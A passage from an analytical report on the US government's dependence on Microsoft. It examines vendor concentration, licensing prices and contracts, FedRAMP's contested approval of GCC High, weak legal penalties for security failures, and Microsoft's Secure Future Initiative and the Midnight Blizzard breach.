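The senators also argued that competition would lower costs and that security should be part of the basic product. They pointed out that the memo named only one vendor, Microsoft, and asked whether the department would issue guidance on making other companies' security tools work with Microsoft's.

The case for buying one suite is that attackers can exploit the gaps between separate products. A suspicious login may mean little until an analyst sees that the same account has just downloaded thousands of emails. A company that makes both the login and email tools can design them to share such information, while an agency that buys them separately must connect them itself. Faehl told ProPublica that Microsoft's bundle replaces a "patchwork of solutions" and spares agencies from managing many contracts. He denied that using Microsoft's products put customers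 at greater risk.

Faehl's argument applies mainly to mixing vendors inside one agency. The government could instead give each department a single suite, but use different vendors for different departments. Each department would then avoid most of the gaps between products, though departments would find it harder to work together.

Spreading departments across vendors changes the pattern of losses more than it changes the average loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of two vendors has a 10% chance of a serious breach in a year, and that the breaches are independent. If every department uses the same vendor, there is a 10% chance that all of them are exposed. If half use each vendor, the chance that all are exposed falls to 1%, but the chance that at least some are exposed rises to 19%. The average number of exposed departments stays the same.

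Splitting the government between vendors is therefore worthwhile if exposing every department at once is more than twice as bad as exposing half of them. This seems likely for an outage, because departments with working computers could cover for some of those without. The harm from espionage depends more on whose email the spies can read. State and Commerce held much of the information Storm-0558 wanted, so moving other departments to a competitor would not have protected that information.

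Concentration can also make a breach more likely, because attackers have more reason to steal a key that opens every department's email. But a large vendor can afford more security staff than a small one. Microsoft had that advantage in 2023 and still left an old signing key in service. The senators' case is therefore strongest where another vendor already has better protections. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that this was true for login tokens.

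### How much federal software comes from Microsoft

Microsoft's critics often cite a market share of 85%. The figure comes from *Monoculture and Market Share* (Banting and Short, 2021), a paper by the research firm Omdia. Google, which sells a competing office suite, commissioned the paper with CCIA, a technology trade group. Banting and Short blamed Microsoft's position partly on bundling and partly on officials taking "the path of least resistance" when they buy software.

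The paper's 85% figure is an estimate of Microsoft's share of office productivity software, such as word processors and spreadsheets, in federal, state and local government combined. A table in the same paper also gives 85% as Microsoft's share of the global market, and the paper does not explain how it reached the same number for US government. More research was planned to check the estimate.

Others have since repeated the estimate without most of these qualifications. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of online companies, omitted them in a letter to GSA after the CrowdStrike outage. *America Needs To Renegotiate Its Most Famous Software Marriage*, an opinion article in The Daily Wire, applied the estimate to federal agencies alone. Its writers were the president of the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, and a principal at CorePoint Strategies, a consulting firm.

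The official figures are lower but cover more kinds of software. GAO asked 24 large agencies which five vendors they had paid the most for licences in the 2021 fiscal year. The 23 that answered reported about $5.16 billion in total, including about $2.4 billion, or 46%, for Microsoft. Cisco came second with about $1.1 billion.

The total covers only part of federal software spending. It leaves out smaller vendors outside each agency's top five, which makes Microsoft's share look larger. It also leaves out the Department of Health and Human Services, which could not supply the data. Agencies reported their own figures, and GAO found their records on individual products inconsistent and incomplete.

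The Daily Wire article also puts Microsoft's share of federal software spending at "roughly a third". That figure may come from misreading a GAO chart that counts how often agencies named each vendor. Microsoft received 36 of 115 mentions, or 31%, but each mention counts the same regardless of how much the agency spent.

The 46% figure is the best available measure of how much agencies pay Microsoft, though it dates from before most of them began paying for G5 under the White House Offer. It does not measure how hard Microsoft is to replace, because an agency can depend more on a cheap login system than on expensive software that few other programs need.

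### Contracts and prices up to 2026

Microsoft made another free offer in September 2025, when GSA announced a deal under OneGov, its programme for negotiating government-wide discounts. G5 customers could have Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, free for up to a year. Agencies had until September 2026 to sign up, and the deal included workshops to help them adopt the products. According to Microsoft's *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025), G5 already had millions of users.

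Like the White House Offer, the deal included a free year and help with adoption. But GSA negotiated it centrally, and it came with discounts for later years, lasting up to 36 months for some products, so an agency could know more about future prices before starting. GSA has made similar introductory deals for AI models, including Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency for a year (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

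GSA estimated that the Microsoft deal could save $3.1 billion in its first year. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that savings from the whole OneGov programme had passed $1.6 billion by August 2026, about half of what GSA had projected for Microsoft alone.

Microsoft raised the list price of G3 by 8% and G5 by 5% on 1 July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Existing customers keep their old prices until renewal. The dollar figures for government customers come from *More Microsoft 365 Licensing Changes for 2026*, a guide by the reseller Apex Digital.

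| Licence, per user per month | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|
| G3, standard government cloud | $36.00 | $39.00 |
| G5, standard government cloud | $57.00 | $60.00 |
| G3, GCC High and Defense Department clouds | $46.80 | $50.70 |
| G5, GCC High and Defense Department clouds | $74.10 | $78.00 |

G5 now costs 54% more than G3, down from 58%. On the standard cloud the difference is still $21 per user per month, or $12.6 million a year for an agency with 50,000 users, before discounts. Microsoft is also adding some security features to G3, including better protection against malicious email. This partly meets the senators' demand for security in the basic product, though G3 customers are paying more for it.

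Microsoft has added a bundle above G5, called G7. It went on sale to customers of its standard government cloud on 1 October 2026, according to Foley's *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1* (2026).

The Pentagon has committed itself further to Microsoft. In May 2026 the department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced a five-year, $9.7 billion agreement to buy Microsoft products through Dell. It replaces dozens of separate contracts and also serves the intelligence agencies and the Coast Guard. Bloomberg Law's *Dell Wins $9.7 Billion Defense Deal to Streamline Software Buys* (2026) reported that the agreement covers both classified and unclassified systems. Dell beat several competitors, but they were competing only to resell Microsoft's licences.

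Officials made a reasonable financial case for the deal. They expect it to save $422 million a year, against average spending of about $1.9 billion. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that pooling the contracts let the department negotiate as one large buyer. Some employees had held several licences for the same software, and her office had to ask around to find out who had bought what, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Targets ‘License Sprawl’ With $9.69B Microsoft Contract*.

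The department also said the change would be "seamless" because the vendor was the same. A competitor would have to match the new discount and also make up for the disruption of switching. Central buying can thus lower the price of Microsoft's products while making it harder for an agency to justify leaving.

*Dell Secures $1.4B USAF Contract for Microsoft 365 Renewal* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Air Force awarded Dell $1.44 billion to renew its Microsoft licences until April 2029. This award may overlap with the larger agreement, so adding the two sums could count some spending twice. The Air Force was among the services that began paying for G5 after the free year. Its next routine chance to choose another vendor will come when these licences expire.

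## Security approval granted because a product was already in use

High switching costs can influence the officials who review a product's security as well as the agencies that buy it. On 26 December 2024, FedRAMP approved GCC High, Microsoft's cloud suite for sensitive government data, although FedRAMP's reviewers had reported that they could not judge how secure the suite was. By then, the Justice Department had used it for almost five years, and other agencies had since adopted it.

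Most of what is known about the review comes from a March 2026 ProPublica investigation. Its reporter read internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

### How Justice adopted GCC High

Some Justice Department officials were nervous about putting court and law enforcement records in the cloud. The department allowed only US citizens to work on its systems unless it granted a waiver, and its technology specialists thought GCC High could meet that requirement. An outside assessor examined GCC High, and then the department evaluated it too. Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP received the file that April.

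Justice could act first because it used the agency route, which lets a department use a product while FedRAMP is still checking it. Many agencies chose this route because FedRAMP could not keep up with demand. But other agencies took Justice's approval as a sign that GCC High met federal standards, and adopted it too.

A few years earlier, FedRAMP might have approved GCC High's file quickly. GAO had found that some agencies' reviews were poor, and FedRAMP had approved many products despite missing details. A former reviewer said that FedRAMP responded by examining new files more closely, and GCC High's file arrived at about that time.

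### The missing diagrams

The reviewers wanted data flow diagrams, which show each step that data takes through a system and where the system encrypts it (scrambles it so that an eavesdropper can't read it). An email in a large cloud service may pass through many servers, some of which may have to decrypt it to process it. FedRAMP requires encryption for data in transit, and without a diagram, a reviewer can't easily tell whether any part of the route is unencrypted.

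Microsoft said that producing diagrams for every service in the suite would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, its email service. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that omitted where data was encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP supplied a template showing the detail it wanted, but Microsoft's diagrams never matched it, and one former reviewer said the review "never got past Exchange."

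Former members of the team said Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams. Microsoft may have found them harder to draw because it built its cloud partly on decades-old software. Two people who had worked on cloud services for federal customers said even Microsoft's engineers struggled to map its products. Microsoft acknowledged that the breadth of its platform created a unique challenge, but said its cloud products met federal requirements.

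Microsoft may therefore have been unable, rather than unwilling, to produce the diagrams. That would do little to reassure an agency, because a vendor that cannot trace its customers' data will struggle to prove that it always protects the data.

### FedRAMP ends the review

In the summer of 2023, the White House's chief information security officer, Chris DeRusha, called FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad. The Storm-0558 hackers had by then read officials' email on Microsoft's cheaper GCC suite, which FedRAMP had approved years before. Conrad came away believing that the White House would support him if he held Microsoft to the same standards as other vendors, and that FedRAMP would take the blame if hackers broke into a product it had approved. DeRusha confirmed this account.

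Conrad told Microsoft in October 2023 that FedRAMP was ending the review. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 detailed technical sessions, but he wrote that "we still lack visibility into the security gaps". Microsoft would have to start again if it still wanted approval. One reviewer told the Justice Department that the team had found a problem each time it saw inside part of the system, which gave it reason to expect more in the parts it had not seen.

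Conrad's decision did not force agencies off the product. An April 2024 post on Microsoft's website, *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)* (Wakeman, 2024), named Homeland Security, Justice, the FBI and the Treasury as users. Wakeman, a Microsoft security architect, told customers that the company was working with FedRAMP on "outstanding administrative concerns". That phrase understated a dispute over whether anyone outside Microsoft could see the suite's security gaps.

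### Justice takes Microsoft's side

John Bergin, a former Army official who handled the review for Microsoft, looked for allies in government. A Justice official told ProPublica that Bergin urged the department to "throw around our weight". At a December 2023 meeting at GSA's headquarters, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of Justice and the outside assessor. Rogers, by then Justice's chief information officer, supported him and criticized FedRAMP's work, according to two people who were there.

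Justice had honest reasons to support approval. It had evaluated the suite itself and considered the cloud an improvement on the government's old data centres. Microsoft says Rogers still stands by the evaluation and thinks FedRAMP wrongly dismissed it. But Justice also had a stake in the result, because removing GCC High would have been expensive and difficult, and without FedRAMP's approval Rogers would have had to answer for any serious hack. Eric Mill, then GSA's executive director for cloud strategy, said Justice was "too sympathetic to Microsoft's claims".

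The Justice Department's support in 2023 was weaker evidence of the suite's security than its original evaluation in 2020, because by 2023 the department had reason to defend its earlier decision and avoid the cost of reversing it.

### Defence contractors adopt it too

The Pentagon also gave companies a way to use GCC High before FedRAMP approved it. Contractors holding certain sensitive information had to use cloud services that either had FedRAMP approval or could show "equivalency". According to Wakeman, the Pentagon's memo let a vendor show equivalency by completing every step of the process except FedRAMP's own review, which was the one check GCC High had not passed.

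Microsoft sold the suite on this basis, and its customers included Boeing. *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* (Salmon, 2024) explained to Microsoft's customers that contractors had to be ready to show assessors the evidence behind any cloud service FedRAMP had not approved. Some contractors still feared that using GCC High broke the rules and that they could lose contracts over it. Pentagon officials added to the pressure for a decision by calling FedRAMP to ask about the stalemate.

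### The second review and the approval

Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team within about a month. The team put aside the argument over diagrams and asked Microsoft for other evidence. It finished reviewing only two of the suite's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how promptly it fixed them.

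The team concluded there was "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said he would expect such language in a refusal.

The team recommended approval anyway. It wrote in its summary, "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". It judged that approving the suite with conditions and further oversight was a "better value". In a cover report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and urged agencies to study the file carefully and take any questions to Microsoft.

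FedRAMP was also short of time. It later described itself as "a program operating in crisis" when the 2025 fiscal year began in October 2024 (FedRAMP, 2025). Nearly 90 cloud services were waiting for approval, and it had planned to finish only 50 that year. By December, clearing the backlog had become its overriding priority, and its board had allowed final reviews to focus on giving agencies the information they needed instead of trying to eliminate all risk.

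FedRAMP did not mention GCC High in that account, but an approval with a warning fits the new approach. ProPublica wrote in April 2026 that FedRAMP approved the suite partly because it lacked the resources to continue the review. A larger staff might have pressed Microsoft for longer, so existing use was probably an important reason for the approval but not the only one.

### Why existing use made refusal harder

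Each new agency that installed GCC High raised both the total cost of refusing it, because that agency might have to move its email and documents elsewhere, and the potential loss from a breach. If the agencies are alike, both totals grow at the same rate, so the number of agencies cancels out of the formula for when leaving is worth the cost. Use by ten agencies instead of two is therefore not in itself a better reason to approve a product.

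The larger change comes when an agency first installs the product and takes on the cost of replacing it. A security problem serious enough to justify refusing the product in early 2020 might not have justified making the Justice Department stop using it in 2024.

The number of users still made refusal harder in practice. Agencies would have immediately felt the burden of switching products and complained about it, while a breach might never have happened. FedRAMP's reviewers also had no estimate of the risk to weigh against that burden. One of them had told the Justice Department, "We can't even quantify the unknowns."

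The number of agencies that would have had to move is uncertain. In November 2026, FedRAMP listed only four agency letters authorizing GCC High. FedRAMP's *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services* lists 97 for the cheaper suite. One letter may cover several parts of a department, so the four may represent many employees. Even so, with so few departments involved, FedRAMP could have discussed a separate plan with each.

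FedRAMP could have refused the approval, which would have discouraged new users, and given existing ones time to leave or obtain the missing evidence. Agencies had kept using the suite after Conrad ended the review in 2023, so a second refusal need not have cut them off immediately. It would have left defence contractors in a more difficult position. ProPublica does not report that FedRAMP estimated the cost of this or any other alternative.

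### Assessors paid by the vendor

Two outside firms assessed GCC High for Microsoft, first Coalfire and then Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer said both firms admitted privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos still recommended GCC High in its official assessment.

FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence about any doubts they would not raise with a client or put in an official report. People who worked with FedRAMP said these private conversations uncovered problems the government might otherwise never have known about.

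But only FedRAMP received what assessors said through the private channel. An agency considering GCC High would read the official assessment, which recommended the product. Agencies must presume that an approved product's file is adequate, and that rule is hard to justify if assessors leave their most serious doubts out of the file.

Kratos disputes the former reviewer's account. It "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it could not fully examine, and it says Microsoft supplied every diagram FedRAMP required. It regards its talks with FedRAMP as normal cooperation. Microsoft said it knew of no private channel. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. GSA did not answer questions about the channel, but said assessors should record problems as formal findings so the vendor can fix them.

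The claim about the two firms rests on one anonymous source, and Kratos may be right about its own work. The private channel is still a bad sign for the whole system, because FedRAMP would not have needed one if it had trusted official assessments to be complete.

FedRAMP was tougher on Kratos, the assessor, than on Microsoft, the vendor. It thought Kratos was not pushing Microsoft hard enough and put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

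### Officials who later joined Microsoft

Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. It said there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the decisions on GCC High, and that both she and the company had followed all the rules. It also hired Lisa Monaco, deputy attorney general until January 2025, as president of global affairs. At the Justice Department, Monaco had launched an initiative against contractors that misrepresent their security. Microsoft said her hiring met all legal and ethical standards and that she does not work on federal contracts.

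ProPublica reports no evidence that either woman made a decision in return for a job. Rogers approved the suite about five years before she joined Microsoft, and ProPublica does not describe Monaco taking part in the review. Justice's dependence on GCC High is enough to explain why it supported the product. Conrad, who had ended the review, also went into industry, joining the security company Zscaler in April 2024, according to Inside Cybersecurity.

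### Microsoft's defence of the approval

Microsoft's main complaint is that FedRAMP had no fixed standard for the diagrams, so vendors had to guess how much detail it wanted. Bergin said the company could never satisfy the reviewers because "there was no standard to draw them to". Microsoft said it found other ways to provide the information.

Vendors need a clear, published standard, and a template given to one company during a review is a poor substitute. But the lack of a published standard does not explain the result of the second review, because that team stopped arguing about diagrams and still could not get enough evidence to judge the suite.

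Bergin also argued that FedRAMP should accept the conclusions of the assessors it had accredited, or raise its objections with them. Vendors would then not have to satisfy two sets of examiners, but FedRAMP would be relying on firms that the vendors pay. In the July 2024 memo, by contrast, Young told FedRAMP to validate vendors' "complex architectures and encryption schemes".

Microsoft replied publicly on the day ProPublica published its story. In the post *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the executive responsible for Office 365 engineering, called the reporting "flawed" but did not identify a specific error. He wrote that Justice, the assessors and FedRAMP had carried out a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". He argued that repeated exchanges are normal for a service this large, as are approvals that leave some items to be fixed later. Agencies' chief information officers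 can read the full security file, and the suite has continuous monitoring and annual audits.

ProPublica agrees that conditional approvals were not unusual. Microsoft told ProPublica that it has met the conditions, which should have reduced the risks FedRAMP knew about. But the second team had examined only two services, so the conditions may not have covered problems in the others.

### What other evidence supports

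Several parts of ProPublica's account have support elsewhere, mostly from Microsoft and FedRAMP themselves.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agencies used GCC High before FedRAMP approved it | Wakeman named four users in 2024 |
| The review took years and left some items to fix | Lorimer confirms both |
| FedRAMP approved the suite on 26 December 2024 | FedRAMP's public listing |
| Reviewers lacked confidence in its security | A summary that ProPublica read; Mill's recollection |
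| Existing use was a reason to approve it | The same summary |
| Assessors had private doubts | One former reviewer; Kratos denies it |

The two most important claims, about the reviewers' doubts and their reason for approving the suite, therefore depend on an internal document that only ProPublica has described publicly. ProPublica's quotations from it are specific, and Microsoft has not said they are false. GSA did not answer written questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP had made "significant reforms to strengthen governance" since 2020. The Justice Department declined to answer questions about GCC High.

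GCC High kept its approval after the story appeared. FedRAMP still listed it as certified in November 2026, and Microsoft was still adding to its government cloud that autumn (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft Fabric reaches the US government cloud, with general availability from October*).

### FedRAMP's capacity in 2025 and 2026

FedRAMP became much smaller soon after it approved GCC High. In late 2024 it had about 80 contractors, who made up most of the later cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Program Shrinking to Core Feds, Monitoring Meetings Canceled*. By July 2025 it had 20 people in total. By September it had 28 and hoped to reach 43 over the following year, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). Its budget fell from $22 million to $11 million during the 2025 fiscal year, and then to $10 million.

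FedRAMP approved far more products with fewer people in fiscal year 2025. By July it had completed 114 approvals, more than double the previous year's total (GSA, 2025). By the end of September it had completed 144 and cut the final review to less than 30 days.

Faster approval helps agencies that would otherwise wait a year or more for useful software, but it leaves reviewers less time to examine a difficult product. If 28 people each worked 2,000 hours a year and spent all of it reviewing 144 products, they could give each product about 390 hours. The first GCC High team spent 480 hours and did not get past email.

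FedRAMP hopes to need fewer hours by automating much of the work. Under FedRAMP 20x, a programme announced in March 2025, vendors supply measurements of their security performance instead of long written descriptions. They can also rely on commercial security standards, and agencies and outside assessors do less of the oversight, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP 20x Initiative Promises Major Changes for Federal Cloud Service Providers* (2025). Regular measurements could reveal slow repairs, one of the problems the second team found, sooner than an annual audit would. They would help less when a vendor cannot show where its system's data goes.

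FedRAMP still disciplines vendors over some failures. In July 2026 it tested whether they answered messages sent to their security contact addresses, and publicly named those that did not respond (FedRAMP, 2026). It gave those that answered late until 4 August to submit a plan to improve. Prompt replies are useful in an emergency, but checking for them is much simpler than examining how a product encrypts data.

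More of the deeper checking now falls to agencies. MeriTalk reported concerns that FedRAMP's cuts would push work onto agencies that were also under pressure to reduce staff. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (June 2026) found that four agencies had fully monitored only three of the eight cloud systems it examined, and that they did not always read the security reports vendors sent them. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but a warning like the one attached to GCC High works only if agencies read and act on it.

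Agencies can still choose a product before FedRAMP approves it. The House Oversight Committee (2024) told GSA that agencies "must vet the safety of a cloud product or service prior to purchase". But in July 2026, Veterans Affairs reminded its staff that a vendor does not need FedRAMP certification to win a cloud contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

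AI products are now going through the new process. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to earn a full 20x certification, at roughly the old "moderate" level. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government held limited certifications from the pilot phase, and an Anthropic product was among nearly 100 that had started the process.

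FedRAMP said that agencies were already widely using products with pilot certifications, though it lacked data on how widely. If FedRAMP later finds that one of these products falls short of the full rules, it will have to decide whether to refuse it, without knowing how many agencies already depend on it.

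## Weak penalties, promised repairs and the case for staying

A vendor that agencies cannot easily drop still has reason to spend more on security if it expects legal penalties such as large fines or lost contracts. The government could have excluded the three vendors from federal contracts, sued them for fraud or punished them for misleading investors. The only case it has brought over any of the three failures accused SolarWinds of misleading investors, and it later dropped that case.

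### Exclusion from federal contracts

The heaviest penalty is to bar a company from new federal contracts. Under procurement rules, a temporary bar is a suspension and a longer one is a debarment. Both apply to the company, unlike CISA's suspension of Orion, which applied only to that product.

Officials need adequate evidence to impose a temporary bar, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The company then has 30 days to challenge it, and the bar generally ends after 12 months if the government has not started legal proceedings. Officials can also use a "show cause notice" to ask a company to explain itself without barring it.

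Subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation gives each agency discretion over whether to exclude a vendor, but allows exclusion only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment". A vendor that has repaired its product can therefore argue that the government no longer needs protection from it. Many cases end in a negotiated agreement, and the law firm Bradley advises contractors to contact the deciding official early.

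Microsoft would have an unusually strong position in such a negotiation. Barring it would stop agencies from buying new licences for software that much of the government runs on, immediately harming the government the ban was meant to protect. Exclusion is a serious threat to a small contractor, but a much weaker one to a company that agencies could not replace within a year. No agency has publicly proposed excluding Microsoft, SolarWinds or CrowdStrike.

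### Fraud suits over security

The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. In 2021, Lisa Monaco launched a Justice Department initiative that uses the act against contractors that break cybersecurity rules or fail to report incidents. She warned of "hefty penalties" (quoted in Cassidy, 2022, *DOJ's Cyberfraud Initiative Targets the Esoteric and Evolving World of Federal Cybersecurity*).

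In these cases, the government argues that a contractor that sends an invoice implies that it has met the important terms of its contract. If the contract requires security controls that the company lacks, the invoice is false. Best Lawyers describes a case against a university research contractor in which the Justice Department used this argument to seek as much as $28 million. The government does not have to show that hackers got in, but it must show that the company knew its claim was false, so a break-in alone is not enough to win a case.

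Settlements have been much smaller than that. Guidehouse and Nan McKay, which had contracts to provide a secure system for housing assistance applications, paid $7.6 million and $3.7 million respectively after a whistleblower sued, according to Robinson & Cole's *Department of Justice Maintains Its False Claims Act Enforcement Focus*. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million. One allegation was that it had failed to correct its self-assessed security score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one, according to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025). That July, Hill ASC paid $14.75 million over its billing for technology services, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Recent Cybersecurity FCA Settlement Demonstrates Heightened FCA Risk to Government Contractors* (2025).

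Even the Hill settlement equals less than three days of spending under the Pentagon's five-year, $9.7 billion agreement for Microsoft products. The act also fits the three main failures poorly because it covers false claims for payment. Failing to retire an old signing key or test an update properly is a security mistake, and Microsoft gave its wrong account of how Storm-0558 got the key in a public post.

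### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

The SEC protects investors, so its case concerned what SolarWinds had told shareholders about its security. In October 2023, it sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. This was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against an individual security chief, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025).

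The SEC accused SolarWinds of exaggerating its security on its website and in promotional material, of understating in its filings the risks it faced, and of making an incomplete first announcement of the Orion attack. It also argued that the company's weak security broke the rules on accounting controls, and that the company lacked proper procedures for telling managers about incidents.

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of these claims in July 2024. He ruled that the promotional statements were "corporate puffery", too vague to sue over, and that the SEC had judged the first announcement with hindsight. He held that accounting controls are meant to keep financial transactions accurate and do not cover flaws in source code or networks. He also found that two misclassified incidents did not prove that the company's reporting procedures had failed.

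The surviving claims concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website about its passwords and access controls. These claims also weakened in 2025, when the SEC agreed that the company had followed several of the practices it described. The two sides announced a settlement in principle that July but never completed it. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case permanently, and SolarWinds paid no penalty. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases.

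Tannenbaum and colleagues see the dismissal as part of a shift in enforcement under the new administration. But the judge had thrown out most of the case before the administration changed, which suggests that securities law was a poor tool for punishing weak security. Many companies also feared that the suit would discourage their security teams from looking for weaknesses, since the government might later use the findings against them.

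### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board and the bills to replace it

The CSRB could not punish anyone, but it could embarrass a vendor by publicly explaining how the vendor had failed. Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025. The order covered all of the department's advisory committees, so it does not appear to have been a response to the Board's criticism of Microsoft. At the time, the Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and it never published a report on the campaign.

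In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The President would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, a power the CSRB lacked, and would have its own engineers and forensic experts. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the board, like the CSRB, would not assign legal fault.

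Markey wrote the bill in response to incidents in which AI models broke into real systems and the companies running them controlled the investigations. Its reviews would centre on attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so a repeat of Storm-0558, in which human spies used a stolen key, might fall outside its scope.

Members of both parties proposed another cyber and AI review board in November, after a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Their proposals also include safeguards for AI agents that the government uses.

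Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress that month and plan closer oversight of CISA's budget cuts and of AI, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). The current bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes them. Democratic control may help a future version of either bill, but President Trump could veto it.

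### Why an agency might reasonably stay

Weak penalties would matter less if vendors repaired their products anyway. After a public security failure, a vendor knows of at least one weakness in its product and has a commercial reason to fix it. A competitor may have a similar flaw that nobody has found yet. An agency that switches vendors loses the benefit of the repair and takes on the risks of migration.

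Even small changes to a large network are slow. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote in November 2026 that testing and installing an existing patch can take weeks or months (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). Replacing the whole product would take longer, and an agency would have to keep patching the old one in the meantime.

This argument depends on the vendor making the repair. It is also weaker where competitors are known to be better protected, as the CSRB found they were for login tokens in 2023.

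### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its main repair programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, about four months after it disclosed the Storm-0558 attack. In the programme's first progress report, in 2024, Microsoft said its login systems for consumers and organizations now created, stored and automatically replaced their signing keys inside hardware security modules, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. These modules are tamper-resistant devices that can sign a token without releasing the key.

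If the system works as Microsoft describes, it fixes two of the faults behind the 2023 attack. A key should no longer leak into an ordinary file, and a stolen key should not work years later. On its own tracking page, Microsoft has since rated its progress on protecting signing keys as "significant", which suggests that some of the work remained.

By April 2025, the programme had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, and five of its 28 objectives were near completion, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). A progress report reviewed in Practical 365's *Practical Protection* said that 92% of employee accounts had phishing-resistant login, which uses methods that a fake website cannot capture, such as a physical security key. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) put the figure at 99.97% in July 2026, though the two figures may not count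 the same accounts.

Geller (2026) reports in *Accountability, oversight and AI* that by September 2026 Microsoft's leaders were saying the overhaul had begun to produce results.

Outside opinion is mixed. Practical 365, a site for Microsoft specialists, thought the company had clearly invested a great deal and advised readers to adopt some of the same measures. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, on the technology news site Thurrott, rejected Microsoft's claim to have undertaken the largest security engineering effort in history, noting that the company had halted work on its core software for a security drive in 2002 but not this time. It still considered the company sincere. The comparison with 2002 is a fair test of how far Microsoft's leaders went, because the CSRB had asked them to consider putting security work ahead of new features.

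Both reviewers were commenting on figures that Microsoft supplied. CISA has not published the yearly comparison of cloud companies that the CSRB wanted. Former employees told ProPublica that FedRAMP is now little more than a rubber stamp, which GSA disputes. No independent audit of the whole initiative is publicly known. Microsoft's reports give agencies good reasons to expect fewer failures, but agencies have to take most of those reasons on trust.

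### The Russian breach of Microsoft's own email

The first serious failure after Storm-0558 began within weeks of the initiative's announcement. In late November 2023, Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian group that had attacked SolarWinds, got into an old test account at Microsoft. The hackers used password spraying, trying common passwords on many accounts. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, they made few attempts and routed them through home internet connections to avoid notice. The account did not require a second login step and had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems.

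From there the hackers read the email of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024. At first they seem to have been looking for what the company knew about them, according to Microsoft (2024). Microsoft promised to apply its current security standards to its old systems immediately, even where this disrupted its business.

The breach shows the limits of the login figures in Microsoft's progress reports. The 92% figure covered employees' everyday work accounts but not service or automated accounts. The hackers needed only one abandoned test account, which such a count could easily miss.

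In January Microsoft said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached its source code. By March it had found that they were using information from the stolen email to get into source code and internal systems. It told the SEC that the breach had "not had a material impact" on its operations, according to Good Morning America.

CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* (2024), by contrast, called the email theft a "grave and unacceptable risk". The stolen messages included correspondence with federal agencies, some of it containing passwords and other login details. The SEC's incident-reporting rules protect investors, so a breach can be immaterial to the vendor's shareholders even if it is grave for agencies.

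The directive required agencies to change any exposed passwords and keys, check their logs for misuse, and work out what the stolen messages had revealed. Most of this was due by 30 April 2024. Agencies relied on Microsoft to tell them which messages contained login details. CISA had used the same legal power to order agencies to disconnect Orion, but this time it ordered only repairs, which the agencies had to make themselves.

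The difference made sense because Orion gave attackers a way into agencies' networks, and disconnecting it closed that route. In 2024 the hackers already had the email, so an agency that stopped using Microsoft's products would still have had to change its passwords.

### The 2025 attacks on SharePoint

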